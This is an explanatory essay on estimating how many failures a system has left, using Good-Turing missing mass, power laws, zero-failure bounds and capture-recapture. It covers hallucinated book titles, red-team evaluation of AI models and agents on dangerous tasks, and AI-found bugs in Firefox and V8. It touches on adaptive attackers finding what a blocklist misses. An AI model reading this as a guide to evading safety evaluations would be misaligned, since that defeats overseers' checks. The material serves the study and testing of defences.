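# When a model's failures do not run out: the limits of blocking them one by one

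## What it means for failures to run out, and how to estimate it

People who run a computer system usually deal with its failures one at a time. When a user reports a crash, a false answer or an abusive reply, an engineer writes a rule to stop that failure from recurring and adds it to a growing list. Antivirus programs that match files against the signatures of known viruses work this way, as do chat services that ban a list of words. The method works well when the failures on the list account for most of those still to come, but badly when new ones keep arriving, and worse when someone searches for failures the list omits.

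A tester can estimate how much a list of failures leaves out, using little information. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War while working to break German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). Ecologists later used it to estimate how many species a survey had missed, and Böhme (2018) applied it to software testing in *STADS*.

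### Generators, failures and defences

A generator is the process that produces the outputs, including the failures. It may be a language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text how to write more), a network that plays a board game, or a team of people writing code. Suppose a library's website uses a language model to recommend books, and the model sometimes recommends a book that does not exist. Each invented title is a failure instance. Together, the invented titles form a failure class, a set of instances with a common cause. In this case, the cause is that the model makes up a plausible title when it has no real one to offer.

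The failure distribution describes how probability is spread over the possible instances of a failure, under a stated way of using or testing the system. Students who ask for poetry and engineers who ask for manuals will get different invented titles from the same model, so the model has a different failure distribution for each use.

Testing also needs an oracle, which is a check that decides what counts as a failure. The library's catalogue is a good one, but most oracles miss some kinds of failure. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that any statistical guarantee from testing covers only the kinds of failure that the oracle can recognise. The results also depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results for language models under three nested definitions. The narrowest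 counts only harmful replies, and the widest also counts other replies that should have been refusals, as well as gibberish.

The library's easiest option is to keep a blocklist. Staff write down each invented title that readers report, and the site suppresses those titles and lets everything else through. A learned filter is a second program that learns from known invented titles and scores each new title by its resemblance to them, so it can catch invented titles that nobody has reported. But it will let through an invented title of an unfamiliar kind and hold back a real book with an odd name.

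With an allowlist, the site looks up every title in the catalogue and shows only those it finds there, so nobody needs to know a single invented title. But the library must have a catalogue, new books stay hidden until somebody enters them, and a real book that is quite wrong for the reader still passes the check. Finally, the developers can change the model itself, for instance by training it to admit when it has no suggestion. This is a generator-level fix, a change to the generator that makes the whole failure class rarer, including instances nobody has seen.

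### Number against probability

The useful measure of the blocklist's quality is the missing mass, which *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) defines as the total probability of everything that has not occurred in the sample. For failures, it is the chance that the next failure is a new one. If the blocklist holds every failure in the sample, the missing mass is also the share of future failures that the blocklist will let through. The number of invented titles still missing from the blocklist is nearly useless as a measure of its quality.

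A model can have infinitely many possible failures even when a few of them account for most of the probability. In a standard family of examples, the possible failure instances are ranked from most common to rarest, and the instance at rank k has probability proportional to k^(−s), for some fixed s greater than 1. This is a power law, and word frequencies in long texts roughly follow one. Larger values of s put more of the probability at the top of the ranking, but the ranking has no end, so the number of possible failures is infinite for every s.

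Now give the defender the best possible blocklist of N entries, the N commonest instances. The share of failure probability it leaves out is the tail of the sum divided by the whole sum:

(sum of k^(−s) over k > N) / (sum of k^(−s) over all k ≥ 1) ≈ N^(1−s) / ((s − 1) · ζ(s))

Here ζ(s), the Riemann zeta function, is the sum in the denominator, and the approximation replaces the sum in the numerator with an integral. For s = 2 the denominator sum is about 1.645, so a list of 1,000 entries leaves out 1/1,645 of the probability, or about 0.06%. For s = 1.1 the sum is about 10.58, so the same list leaves out 0.501/1.058, or about 47%, and a list of a million entries still leaves out about 24%.

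The formula also implies that the defender must multiply the list's length by 2^(1/(s−1)) to halve what it leaves out. That factor is 2 when s = 2 and 1,024 when s = 1.1, and it applies again for each further halving. Reducing what is left out to 1% takes about 60 entries when s = 2 and about 6 × 10^19 when s = 1.1.

Both generators have infinitely many failures, yet one of them is easy to handle with a list. Conversely, if a generator has only a million possible failures, all equally likely, a list of 1,000 still leaves out 99.9% of the probability. So "the failures run out" has to mean that the missing mass falls to a tolerable level after a practical amount of testing, rather than that the number of failures is finite. For any fixed distribution, the missing mass eventually shrinks towards zero, so whether the failures run out in this sense depends on how fast it shrinks.

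### Estimating the missing mass from a sample

The library doesn't know its value of s, and its failures may not follow a power law at all. But it can collect a sample of failures and count the singletons, which are the distinct instances that occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by the sample size.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let the instances have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Instance j stays out of n independent draws with probability (1 − p_j)^n, so the expected missing mass after n draws is the sum over all j of p_j(1 − p_j)^n. Consider next a sample with one more draw. Instance j turns up exactly once among n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1) · p_j · (1 − p_j)^n, because its one appearance can fall on any of the n + 1. The two sums differ only by the factor n + 1, and therefore:

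(n + 1) × (expected missing mass after n draws) = expected number of singletons in n + 1 draws

This estimate can be explained without algebra. If n + 1 draws are put in random order, the last is a kind of failure not seen in the first n exactly when it is a singleton in the whole set. Each draw is equally likely to come last, so the probability that the last one is new is the expected number of singletons divided by n + 1. Replacing the expected number with the observed number and ignoring the difference between n and n + 1 gives the estimate. The argument doesn't depend on how many kinds of failure exist or on the shape of their distribution.

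Suppose the library collects 1,000 failures and finds 500 distinct invented titles among them, 400 of which occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 400/1,000, so the next invented title has a 40% chance of being new. A blocklist of all 500 titles would therefore stop about 60% of future failures. The blocklist would score 100% on the 1,000 failures used to build it, so testing it on them can't show how well it would stop future ones.

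The 1,000 draws here are all failures. A tester who samples all outputs can instead count the singletons among the failures and divide by the number of outputs. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses this version, with "interesting" items in the place of failures. If the library went through 50,000 recommendations to find its 1,000 failures, the chance that the next recommendation is a new invented title is 400/50,000, or 0.8%. The 40% is also correct, but it is the chance that the next failure is new, so it measures how much the blocklist misses. The 0.8% measures how often readers would meet a new failure, and quoting it alone can make the blocklist look better than it is.

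Estimates like the 40% run slightly high on average, by at most 1/n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts their worst-case mean squared error, over all distributions, between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For n = 1,000, that is a typical error of at most 2.5 percentage points. A guarantee at a stated confidence level is much looser. The bound that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz allows an error of 16 points either way at 95% confidence and n = 1,000. That margin matters little here, because a true value of 24% would rule out the library's blocklist about as clearly as one of 56%, but it would matter a lot for an estimate of 2%.

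Good-Turing estimates are less reliable when the sample is small. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model was asked fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Its answers named six countries, three of them only once, so Good-Turing estimates the missing mass at 3/15, or 20%. The true value in the example is 21%, but the close match is partly luck, because one singleton more or fewer would have moved the estimate by almost seven points. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50% when singletons make up much of the sample, since they reason that such a sample does not support a confident figure in either direction.

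### The discovery curve

A tester can plot the number of distinct failures found against the effort spent. This plot is called the discovery curve, and it saturates when further testing under the same conditions almost never finds a new failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs, a case that does saturate. After 25 encounters, the true missing mass (the probability that the next encounter is with an undiscovered bug) averaged 27.7%, and the Good-Turing estimate of it averaged 29.3%. Both were about 0.6% after 100 encounters and zero to four decimal places after 200.

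Their title describes the estimate as an upper bound, but it exceeds the true value only on average. In single samples of 25, it did so only 53% of the time, so a developer who needs a reliable upper bound has to add a margin for sampling error.

Under a power law the curve looks quite different. Ben-Hamou and colleagues restate a theorem of the mathematician Samuel Karlin, by which the number of distinct items in n draws grows in proportion to n^(1/s). It never levels off, for s = 2 or for s = 1.1; as *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes* notes, it grows without limit whenever there are infinitely many possibilities. The missing mass, meanwhile, falls in proportion to n^(1/s − 1). Putting in the constants gives these approximate figures:

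| | s = 2 | s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct failures after 1,000 draws | 43 | 656 |
| Chance that the next failure is new | 2.2% | 60% |
| Distinct failures after 1,000,000 draws | 1,380 | 350,000 |
| Chance that the next failure is new | 0.07% | 32% |

These lists do worse than the ideal ones above because a tester does not know which instances are most common and has to add them in the order they turn up.

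In *NOVA*, a study of how AI systems might discover new knowledge, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) arrive at the same law, expressed as the number of draws needed to find D distinct items, which grows as D^s. Finding ten times as many items takes 100 times as many draws at s = 2, but only about 13 times as many at s = 1.1. The lower value is good for someone looking for theorems but bad for someone compiling a blocklist. It may not seem bad at the time, because a team that files 656 new reports from its first 1,000 failures will appear to be doing very well.

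Singletons help to tell the cases apart. Under a power law, the number of singletons divided by the number of distinct items approaches 1/s as the sample grows. In the library's sample that ratio is 400/500, or 0.8, which suggests an s of 1.25. A formula that Ben-Hamou and colleagues derive for doubling a sample then predicts about 370 new titles in the next 1,000 failures, after which the missing mass would still be about 35%. To reduce it from 40% to 10%, the library would need roughly a thousand times its present sample. That last figure is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that the power law continues far beyond the library's sample. The older Good-Toulmin formula doesn't assume a power law. It predicts the number of new items in a second sample of equal size as the number seen once in the first, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Vipulanandan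 and colleagues note that it works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that.

### What zero failures shows

When a test turns up no failures, there are no singletons, so Good-Turing estimates the missing mass of failures as zero, which is not credible. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of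 operations with no deaths or complications.

A thousand clean trials thus put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. On a system with a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The bound is the rate at which a thousand trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so the clean record is compatible with a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next thousand.

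Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean record on a set of hostile prompts should change an opinion about an AI model. Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection. If the dispute is whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, this result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the dispute is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. A test of this size therefore provides substantial evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur concludes that no fixed set of prompts of feasible size is enough to assess sufficiently rare harms, and that other kinds of evidence are needed.

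A clean record of single attempts is even weaker evidence about a long campaign. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators start an AI agent at the beginning of each step ten times, and it fails all forty times. If every failure in the real world sends the agent back to the beginning of the task, then at 97.5% confidence it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

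The 3/n rule also gives a simple way to test a blocklist. Suppose the library closes its blocklist, collects 300 more failures, and finds that all of them are already on the list. Then, at 95% confidence, the blocklist lets through at most 1% of failures under the present pattern of use.

### What the estimates assume

Good-Turing and the 3/n rule both assume that the draws are independent, but often they are not. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give the example of words in a sentence, which depend on the words before them. Testers create a similar dependence when they find one failure and then try twenty variations on it. The repeats enlarge the sample without adding singletons, so the estimate of the missing mass is too low. Record-keeping can also make the estimate too high. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against curated bug lists with a single entry for each bug, because these lists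 omit how many users encountered it. Every bug is then a singleton, and the estimate is 100% however thorough the testing was.

The tester also needs a fixed rule for when two failures count as the same. The fifteen answers about oil producers make six groups by country. If all fifteen had used different wording, counting distinct strings would have given fifteen singletons and a missing mass of 100%. Either count can be valid, but for judging a defence, the right unit is whatever the defence matches. An invented title with a different subtitle is a new failure if the blocklist compares titles letter by letter, but not if it matches a pattern that covers both titles.

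Finally, the distribution must not change, and the sample must come from the distribution that people care about. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast sampling by a program that throws random inputs at software with sampling by the population of users. Singletons divided by sample size is a good estimate in either case, but with the program it gives the chance that the next random input exposes something new. The estimate applies to what people will encounter only if the sample comes from the user population. They add that a bug archive covering many releases mixes many distributions, so its estimates never settle.

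### When the failure distribution moves

A change in use is the mildest way the distribution can shift. Suppose the library's blocklist catches 99% of failures, and then a university sends its students to the site. A tenth of all failures now come from requests on technical subjects, where the blocklist catches only 20%. The share of failures that get past the list is now 0.9 × 1% plus 0.1 × 80%, or 8.9%, nearly nine times what it was, although neither the model nor the list has changed. Estimating the new rate requires a new sample from the new use. Changes to the generator also require a new sample. Avestimehr and colleagues study a model that retrains on its own accepted outputs, and conclude that Good-Turing then describes only the current batch and cannot be used to estimate what the whole process has yet to find.

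Blocking can change the distribution of failures. Suppose one recommendation in five is an invented title, and the blocklist covers 60% of the failure probability. If the site shows nothing whenever a blocked title comes up, the share of requests that end in an invented title drops from 20% to 8%. But showing nothing annoys readers, so the developers let the model try again until it produces a title that is not on the list. If failures occur at random, a retry is as likely to succeed as any other attempt, and the failure rate is 0.08/0.88, or about 9%, still well below the original 20%.

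Now suppose instead that the failures are concentrated. The model invents a title only when it knows no suitable book, which happens on one request in five, and then it does so every time. When a title is blocked, the model invents another, so the failure rate stays at 20%. This is displacement, the appearance of a new failure in place of a blocked one. The blocklist's records can't distinguish this case from the previous one, because the list blocks the same share of first attempts in both. Distinguishing them requires a new count of failures across all titles, made after the block.

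Displacement also happens in ordinary software, where one bug can hide others. While a program crashes at the sign-in screen, nobody encounters the bugs on later pages. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that this does not threaten their estimate, since the users who reach the hidden bugs cannot outnumber those who reach the bug in front. That inequality is correct, but it offers limited reassurance because testers may have seen the bug in front hundreds of times. It then contributes no singletons, yet repairing it lets all the users it stopped reach untested parts of the program. They say their estimate holds for the program as it stands, so it may not hold after the repair changes the program.

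A blocklist that works well in ordinary use can fail against an adaptive attacker, an opponent who knows the defence and searches for what it misses. In the earlier power-law example with s = 2, the ideal blocklist of 1,000 entries is nearly perfect against ordinary use. But an attacker who merely draws failures at random will need only about 1,650 of them to find one that is not on the list, which a script could do in an afternoon. With s = 1.1, the attacker will need about two. The attacker can then use that failure every time, so the share of failures that get past the list rises to 100%. Against such an attacker, missing mass measures how long a random search would take rather than what share of failures will get through, and an intelligent search will take less time.

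One response is for testers to attack the system themselves. Kaur illustrates this with made-up rates for a team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed collection used to test for a harm rate of one in a thousand. The evidence comes from the difference between the two rates, so a team that breaks 90% of all systems, safe or not, provides none when it fails. Nobody knows these rates for a real team, so the calculation is more useful for choosing what kind of test to run than for scoring one.

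Even good testers may look in different places from the eventual attacker. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson notes that in a large program "different testers find different bugs". If a defender has found and fixed a tenth of a big pool of equally obscure bugs, an attacker who finds just one has a 90% chance of holding a bug that the defender missed. Even if only 1% of the bugs in a system like Windows 2000 affect security, Anderson argues, the attacker just needs about a hundred helpers, which raises the attacker's costs but doesn't change the argument. He adds that the argument applies only when there are enough different vulnerabilities to do statistics with, since a diligent defender would find every bug in a program that had only 20.

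It is also an argument about defending by finding and removing holes. *The worst truism in information security*, an essay against the saying that an attacker needs only one bug, lists measures that help without removing any bugs. A sandbox confines each part of a program, so an attacker has to chain several vulnerabilities to get anywhere. Hashing passwords makes a stolen database less useful to an attacker. Monitoring can identify a successful intruder and shorten the time they have to do damage. The defender can take all of these measures without knowing which failure to expect.

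## Software bugs found by fuzzing and by AI

With software bugs, the generator is the team that writes the code. A bug is a failure class because many different inputs can trigger it, and fixing the bug prevents all the failures they would cause. A fix is therefore stronger than a blocklist entry. But a team that fixes bugs one at a time has much the same problem as the library with its invented titles, because it needs to know how much trouble the bugs it hasn't found will cause.

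Testers find many bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) traces the technique to a 1990 proposal by Miller and colleagues. A fuzzer might take a valid image file, change a few bytes at random, open the result in an image viewer, and repeat this many times a second. It usually detects a bug by a crash or by an alarm from a checking tool such as AddressSanitizer, which catches memory misuse. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep any input that reaches a new part as a starting point for further changes.

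### Bugs as species

In the STADS framework ("software testing and analysis as discovery of species"), Böhme treats each test input as an animal that an ecologist catches. A species can be whatever the tester hopes to discover, such as a bug or a new path through the code. Crashes are rare, so Böhme's main example defines a species by both the path an input takes and whether the program crashes. An input that exposes a new crash then always belongs to a new species, so the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a new crash.

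Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 were singletons. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass was therefore about 7 in a million. Böhme estimated how many paths remained with Chao1, a formula from ecology that puts the number of unseen species at roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here f₁ was 447 and f₂ was 70, which gives 1,427 unseen paths, so AFL had found about 78% of an estimated total of 6,371.

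Twelve hours later, the number of paths seen only once had fallen to 95, and the number seen twice to 42. The estimated missing mass was down to 8 in ten million, and Chao1 implied that only about 107 paths remained. Böhme advises that the tester should probably stop at this point, but AFL ran until the end of the week. By then it had tried 973 million inputs, none of which caused a crash, and had found 5,392 of a newly estimated 5,408 paths.

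The advice was sensible, but the estimate behind it was too low. AFL had found about 5,100 paths after one day, so the other six days added about 300, nearly three times as many as Chao1 had implied were left. One likely reason is that AFL doesn't sample from a fixed distribution. Each new path gives it a new starting point, which may lead to others. Böhme's forecasts of how much of the code AFL would execute were also too low early on. After ten minutes, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for the fifteenth minute was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most forecasts made later in the campaign were correct to within a percentage point.

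Böhme adds that these statistics cover only the inputs that this fuzzer can generate from its starting files. They can therefore exclude bugs in code the fuzzer has already run many times. Google (2024) describes a function in the cJSON project that a fuzzer was already testing, using a small program written by a person to feed inputs to the function. When an AI model wrote a different program to do this, the fuzzer found a new vulnerability in the same function. Google explains that running every line of code does not guarantee finding every bug, because the same lines can behave differently under different settings.

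### What the next bug costs

A tester whose fuzzer has stopped finding bugs can buy more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much this helps. They ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then estimated how larger fleets would perform by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, so a bug that one machine found after eight minutes counted as one that eight machines would find after one minute. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead, which makes large fleets look better than they are.

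Adding machines greatly sped up the rediscovery of known bugs. In one set of 25 programs, a single machine needed 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a certain number of vulnerabilities, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute. Extra machines helped much less in finding new bugs. Each doubling of the machines added about the same number of new discoveries, so finding new bugs at a steady rate required exponentially more machines. Most measures fitted this pattern closely, but on some programs extra machines helped even less. In 45 minutes on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the code than eight.

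The explanation lies in how rare the bugs are. If a random input triggers a bug with probability p, the fuzzer will typically need about 1/p inputs to find it. Böhme and Falk simulated bugs whose rarity was spread evenly over doublings, so that there were as many bugs with odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million. Each doubling of the number of inputs then brings the same number of new bugs within reach. Call that number c. After n inputs the fuzzer has found about c · log₂(n) bugs, up to a constant, and the missing mass is the slope of that curve:

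missing mass after n inputs ≈ c / (n · ln 2) ≈ 1.44c/n

The distribution that Böhme and Falk call a power law has a much thinner tail than those in the k^(−s) family. The number of bugs found grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs n, rather than as a power of n, so the missing mass (the chance that the next input triggers a new bug) shrinks very fast. With c = 1, it is about 1.4 in a billion after a billion inputs. Because this chance is so low, the next bug takes many inputs to find and is unlikely to affect anyone whose inputs resemble the fuzzer's.

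An attacker with the same fuzzer faces the same costs. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. To find five more in a month, an attacker would need about 250 million machines. With 5 million, by the same rule, the attacker could expect about 0.75 of a bug, since a doubling is 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale and 15% of five is 0.75. (Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding a bug at about 15%, apparently without multiplying by the five.)

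Their evidence is better for code coverage than for bugs. Each program in the set of 25 had one known vulnerability to find, and LibFuzzer stops at the first crash. The "next vulnerability" in these results is therefore usually in a different program, and the figures don't show how bugs are distributed within a single program. Coverage within a program didn't always grow smoothly. On libxml2 it unexpectedly sped up, and a three-month run showed two phases of straight-line growth, so a forecast made during the first phase would have been poor.

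*UltraFuzz* (2020) reports a system whose speed rose faster than the number of machines, and suggests that this might threaten Böhme and Falk's law. The effect may be smaller than that, because if N machines did the work of N^1.2, the number of discoveries would grow with log₂(N^1.2), which is 1.2 · log₂(N). Each new bug would require fewer additional machines, but a steady supply of new bugs would still require exponentially more machines.

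A more important limit is that the law describes running the same fuzzer faster, but a tester can also switch to a better one. One practitioner told Böhme and Falk that better ways of changing inputs can reduce costs by orders of magnitude. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models four kinds of search. The simplest, a fuzzer that changes inputs blindly, finds almost nothing after the first few months, while the other three still find vulnerabilities after ten years. A bug that random changes would expose once in a trillion inputs may be fairly obvious to someone reading the code.

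### Firefox in 2026

Language models can now read code well enough to find bugs, as they have begun to do in Mozilla's browser Firefox. Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 Firefox security bugs a month, according to the monthly figures that the programmer Simon Willison gives from Mozilla's chart. The total for the year was 258. Mozilla had been fuzzing Firefox for years, and the steady monthly count could have suggested that few old bugs were left.

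In February 2026 Mozilla began scanning Firefox's code with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. That is more than the number of security bugs from all sources in all of 2025. Mozilla's monthly total of security bugs rose from 25 in January to 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

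Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the April figure. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 bugs, and Mozilla found another 111 itself, about a third of them with fuzzing and other older techniques. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Among the published examples, one bug was 20 years old and another was 15. Fuzzers had for years missed a third bug, in which a very small test page with a table of more than 65,535 rows was enough to overflow a 16-bit number.

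Mozilla's system tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The system can then run the test case to separate real bugs from plausible mistakes. Mozilla had tried earlier models without this step, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will finally be able to find them all. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the defender doesn't yet know about.) The first claim is true but settles little, because what matters is the missing mass, not the number of defects. The second is true only if the missing mass is small for an attacker's search methods as well as for Mozilla's.

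A record month doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain. The new tool might have found 271 out of 300 or out of 30,000, and the chart would look the same. A fall in discoveries while the search stayed the same would be better evidence that they were running out. In May, Mozilla wrote that it was pleased with the trajectory but had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Its advisory for Firefox 153, from July 2026, credits outside researchers with several high-severity bugs, including an escape from the browser's sandbox. The advisory for Firefox 154, from August, lists another sandbox escape from an outside researcher and two memory errors reported by Amy Burnett of OpenAI. These reports show that Mozilla's search had missed some bugs, but not whether the rate of discovery was falling.

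### Estimating a total from two searches

A tester can learn more from two different searches of the same program by checking how often they find the same bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. BigSleep is an AI agent that reviews new code once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

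From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli filed 316 reports and BigSleep filed 441. Counting only reports labelled "vulnerability" left 178 for Fuzzilli and 95 for BigSleep. Groß then removed duplicates, reports of intended behaviour and anything that hadn't led to a fix, which left 37 and 45. Each filter changed which tool had more reports. One Fuzzilli report was opened and closed on the same day without any developer touching it, probably because it was a duplicate that the tracking system had missed when its crash looked slightly different.

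The two systems had a 25% overlap in the bugs they reported. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%.

Ecologists use such overlaps to count animals, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For two searches that find n₁ and n₂ bugs, with m in common, the same reasoning gives:

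estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

For V8, n₁ × n₂ is 37 × 45, or 1,665. The value of m depends on whether the shared bugs are 25% of all the distinct bugs found or 25% of the bugs one of the systems found. The table shows the result for each reading, and also for an overlap of 60% with the same 37 and 45 bugs. The 60% comes from a different set of bugs, so that result is only an illustration.

| Overlap as a share of | Overlap | Found by either system | Estimated total | Missed by both |
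|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct bugs found | 25% | 66 | 102 | 36 |
| BigSleep's 45 | 25% | 71 | 148 | 77 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 25% | 73 | 180 | 107 |
| All distinct bugs found | 60% | 51 | 54 | 3 |
| BigSleep's 45 | 60% | 55 | 62 | 7 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 60% | 60 | 75 | 15 |

The number of bugs that both systems missed could thus be 3 or 107. Groß suspects that the 25% is too low, which would make the totals in the first three rows too high. It could be too low because engineers fix a bug soon after one system reports it, before the other can find it.

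A second bias usually works in the other direction, making the estimate too low. The formula assumes that the second system is no more likely to find a bug the first one found than any other bug. But some bugs are easier for any system to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs, each of which either system finds with probability 40%, and 100 hard ones, each of which either finds with probability 5%. Each system will find about 45 bugs, and on average they will share 16.25, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is 45 × 45 / 16.25, or about 125, when the true total is 200.

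More generally, let a and b be the two systems' probabilities of finding a bug, with averages ā and b̄ over all N bugs. The expected value of m, the number of shared bugs, is N(ā · b̄ + cov(a, b)). If both systems tend to find the same bugs, the covariance is positive, m is larger than the formula assumes and the estimate is too low. If they specialise in different bugs, the covariance can be negative and the estimate too high. Fuzzilli and BigSleep do specialise to some extent. Groß concludes that they complement each other, because a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of them.

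The estimate is least informative about bugs that neither system can find. Adding a thousand of them to the example would leave the estimate at 125, because the 45s and the 16.25 would stay the same. Both V8 systems also look for bugs in newly added code, so even a perfect estimate from their results would give little information about V8's older code.

### When a search stops finding bugs

Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, makes this a general objection. When a search stops finding bugs, there may still be bugs that a different method would find. Saxe borrows the security researcher Halvar Flake's comparison to fishing in a murky lake. When the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or the angler may need a different rod or a net.

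radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, has more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes years of fuzzing and other testing, followed by early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's bug-finding programme. The maintainer fixed everything Daybreak found, and a discovery curve drawn at that point would have looked flat. Later that year, Anthropic's scanner produced 372 reports on the same project, and pancake could find no false alarms among them. Some of those bugs may have been introduced in the meantime, but it is hard to believe that most were.

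Results from a single tool also vary a lot between projects. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found only one vulnerability, of low severity. Curl may be in excellent condition, or the search may not have suited it well, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Better tools for reading code won't be enough to find some bugs. Saxe gives the example of a medical database that only doctors with US citizenship should be able to read. If the program also admits nurse practitioners, that is a serious bug, but the code may not reveal it, because the rule may exist only in the hospital's policies or in somebody's head. The program doesn't crash, and AddressSanitizer reports no error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers a broader family of bugs, in which software breaks unstated rules for how it should work. These bugs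 rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Methods for finding these bugs can therefore improve, but if a rule isn't in anything the model can read, somebody has to supply it.

Mozilla is optimistic partly because it has found no category of vulnerability that human experts can find and Mythos Preview can't, and because the model has found no bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla also argues that Firefox won't turn out to contain vast numbers of bugs beyond human comprehension. It describes Firefox as complex but "not arbitrarily complex", because its programmers built it in modules so that people could reason about whether it was correct.

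The comparison with people is good evidence that attackers have lost an advantage. An attacker could once spend months of expert labour finding a bug that automated tools would have missed. If the tools can now find the same bugs with far less labour, defenders can find them first. The comparison is weaker evidence that few bugs remain. Human experts and a model that has learned from human writing may well overlook the same bugs, and their agreement would then lead to an underestimate of how many remain, as positive covariance does in the capture-recapture example.

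The argument from design is better, I think it fair to say, as an argument about kinds of bug than about their number.

 

Modular code limits how strange a bug can be, and people can usually understand a bug once it has been found. But Mozilla's bug went unreported for 15 years, even though anyone could read the code around it. It depended on a careful combination of rare conditions in distant parts of the browser.

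Saxe and Mozilla disagree less than their titles suggest. Saxe counts memory errors, which make up much of what Mozilla published, among the easy bugs that cheap AI can find and fix with little human help. Saxe also expects that defenders can make it quite expensive for attackers to find bugs first. They still disagree about whether anyone can know that the easy bugs are gone, and Saxe has the better argument there. Mozilla's evidence makes it plausible that such bugs will become rare in code that people understand and seldom change, but a search that finds none won't confirm this unless quite different searches also find none.

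### New code and new bugs

Most programs do change, and each change can add bugs. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, proposes two signs that a project is running out of them. The first is that the age of newly found vulnerabilities falls towards zero, because if tools can find nearly everything, the old bugs will soon be gone and only recent ones will be left to find. The second is that the number of bug fixes drops rapidly. In curl's records, neither the age nor the number of fixes had started to fall. Stenberg admits that one project is very weak evidence, and wonders whether the number of fixes might rise before it falls.

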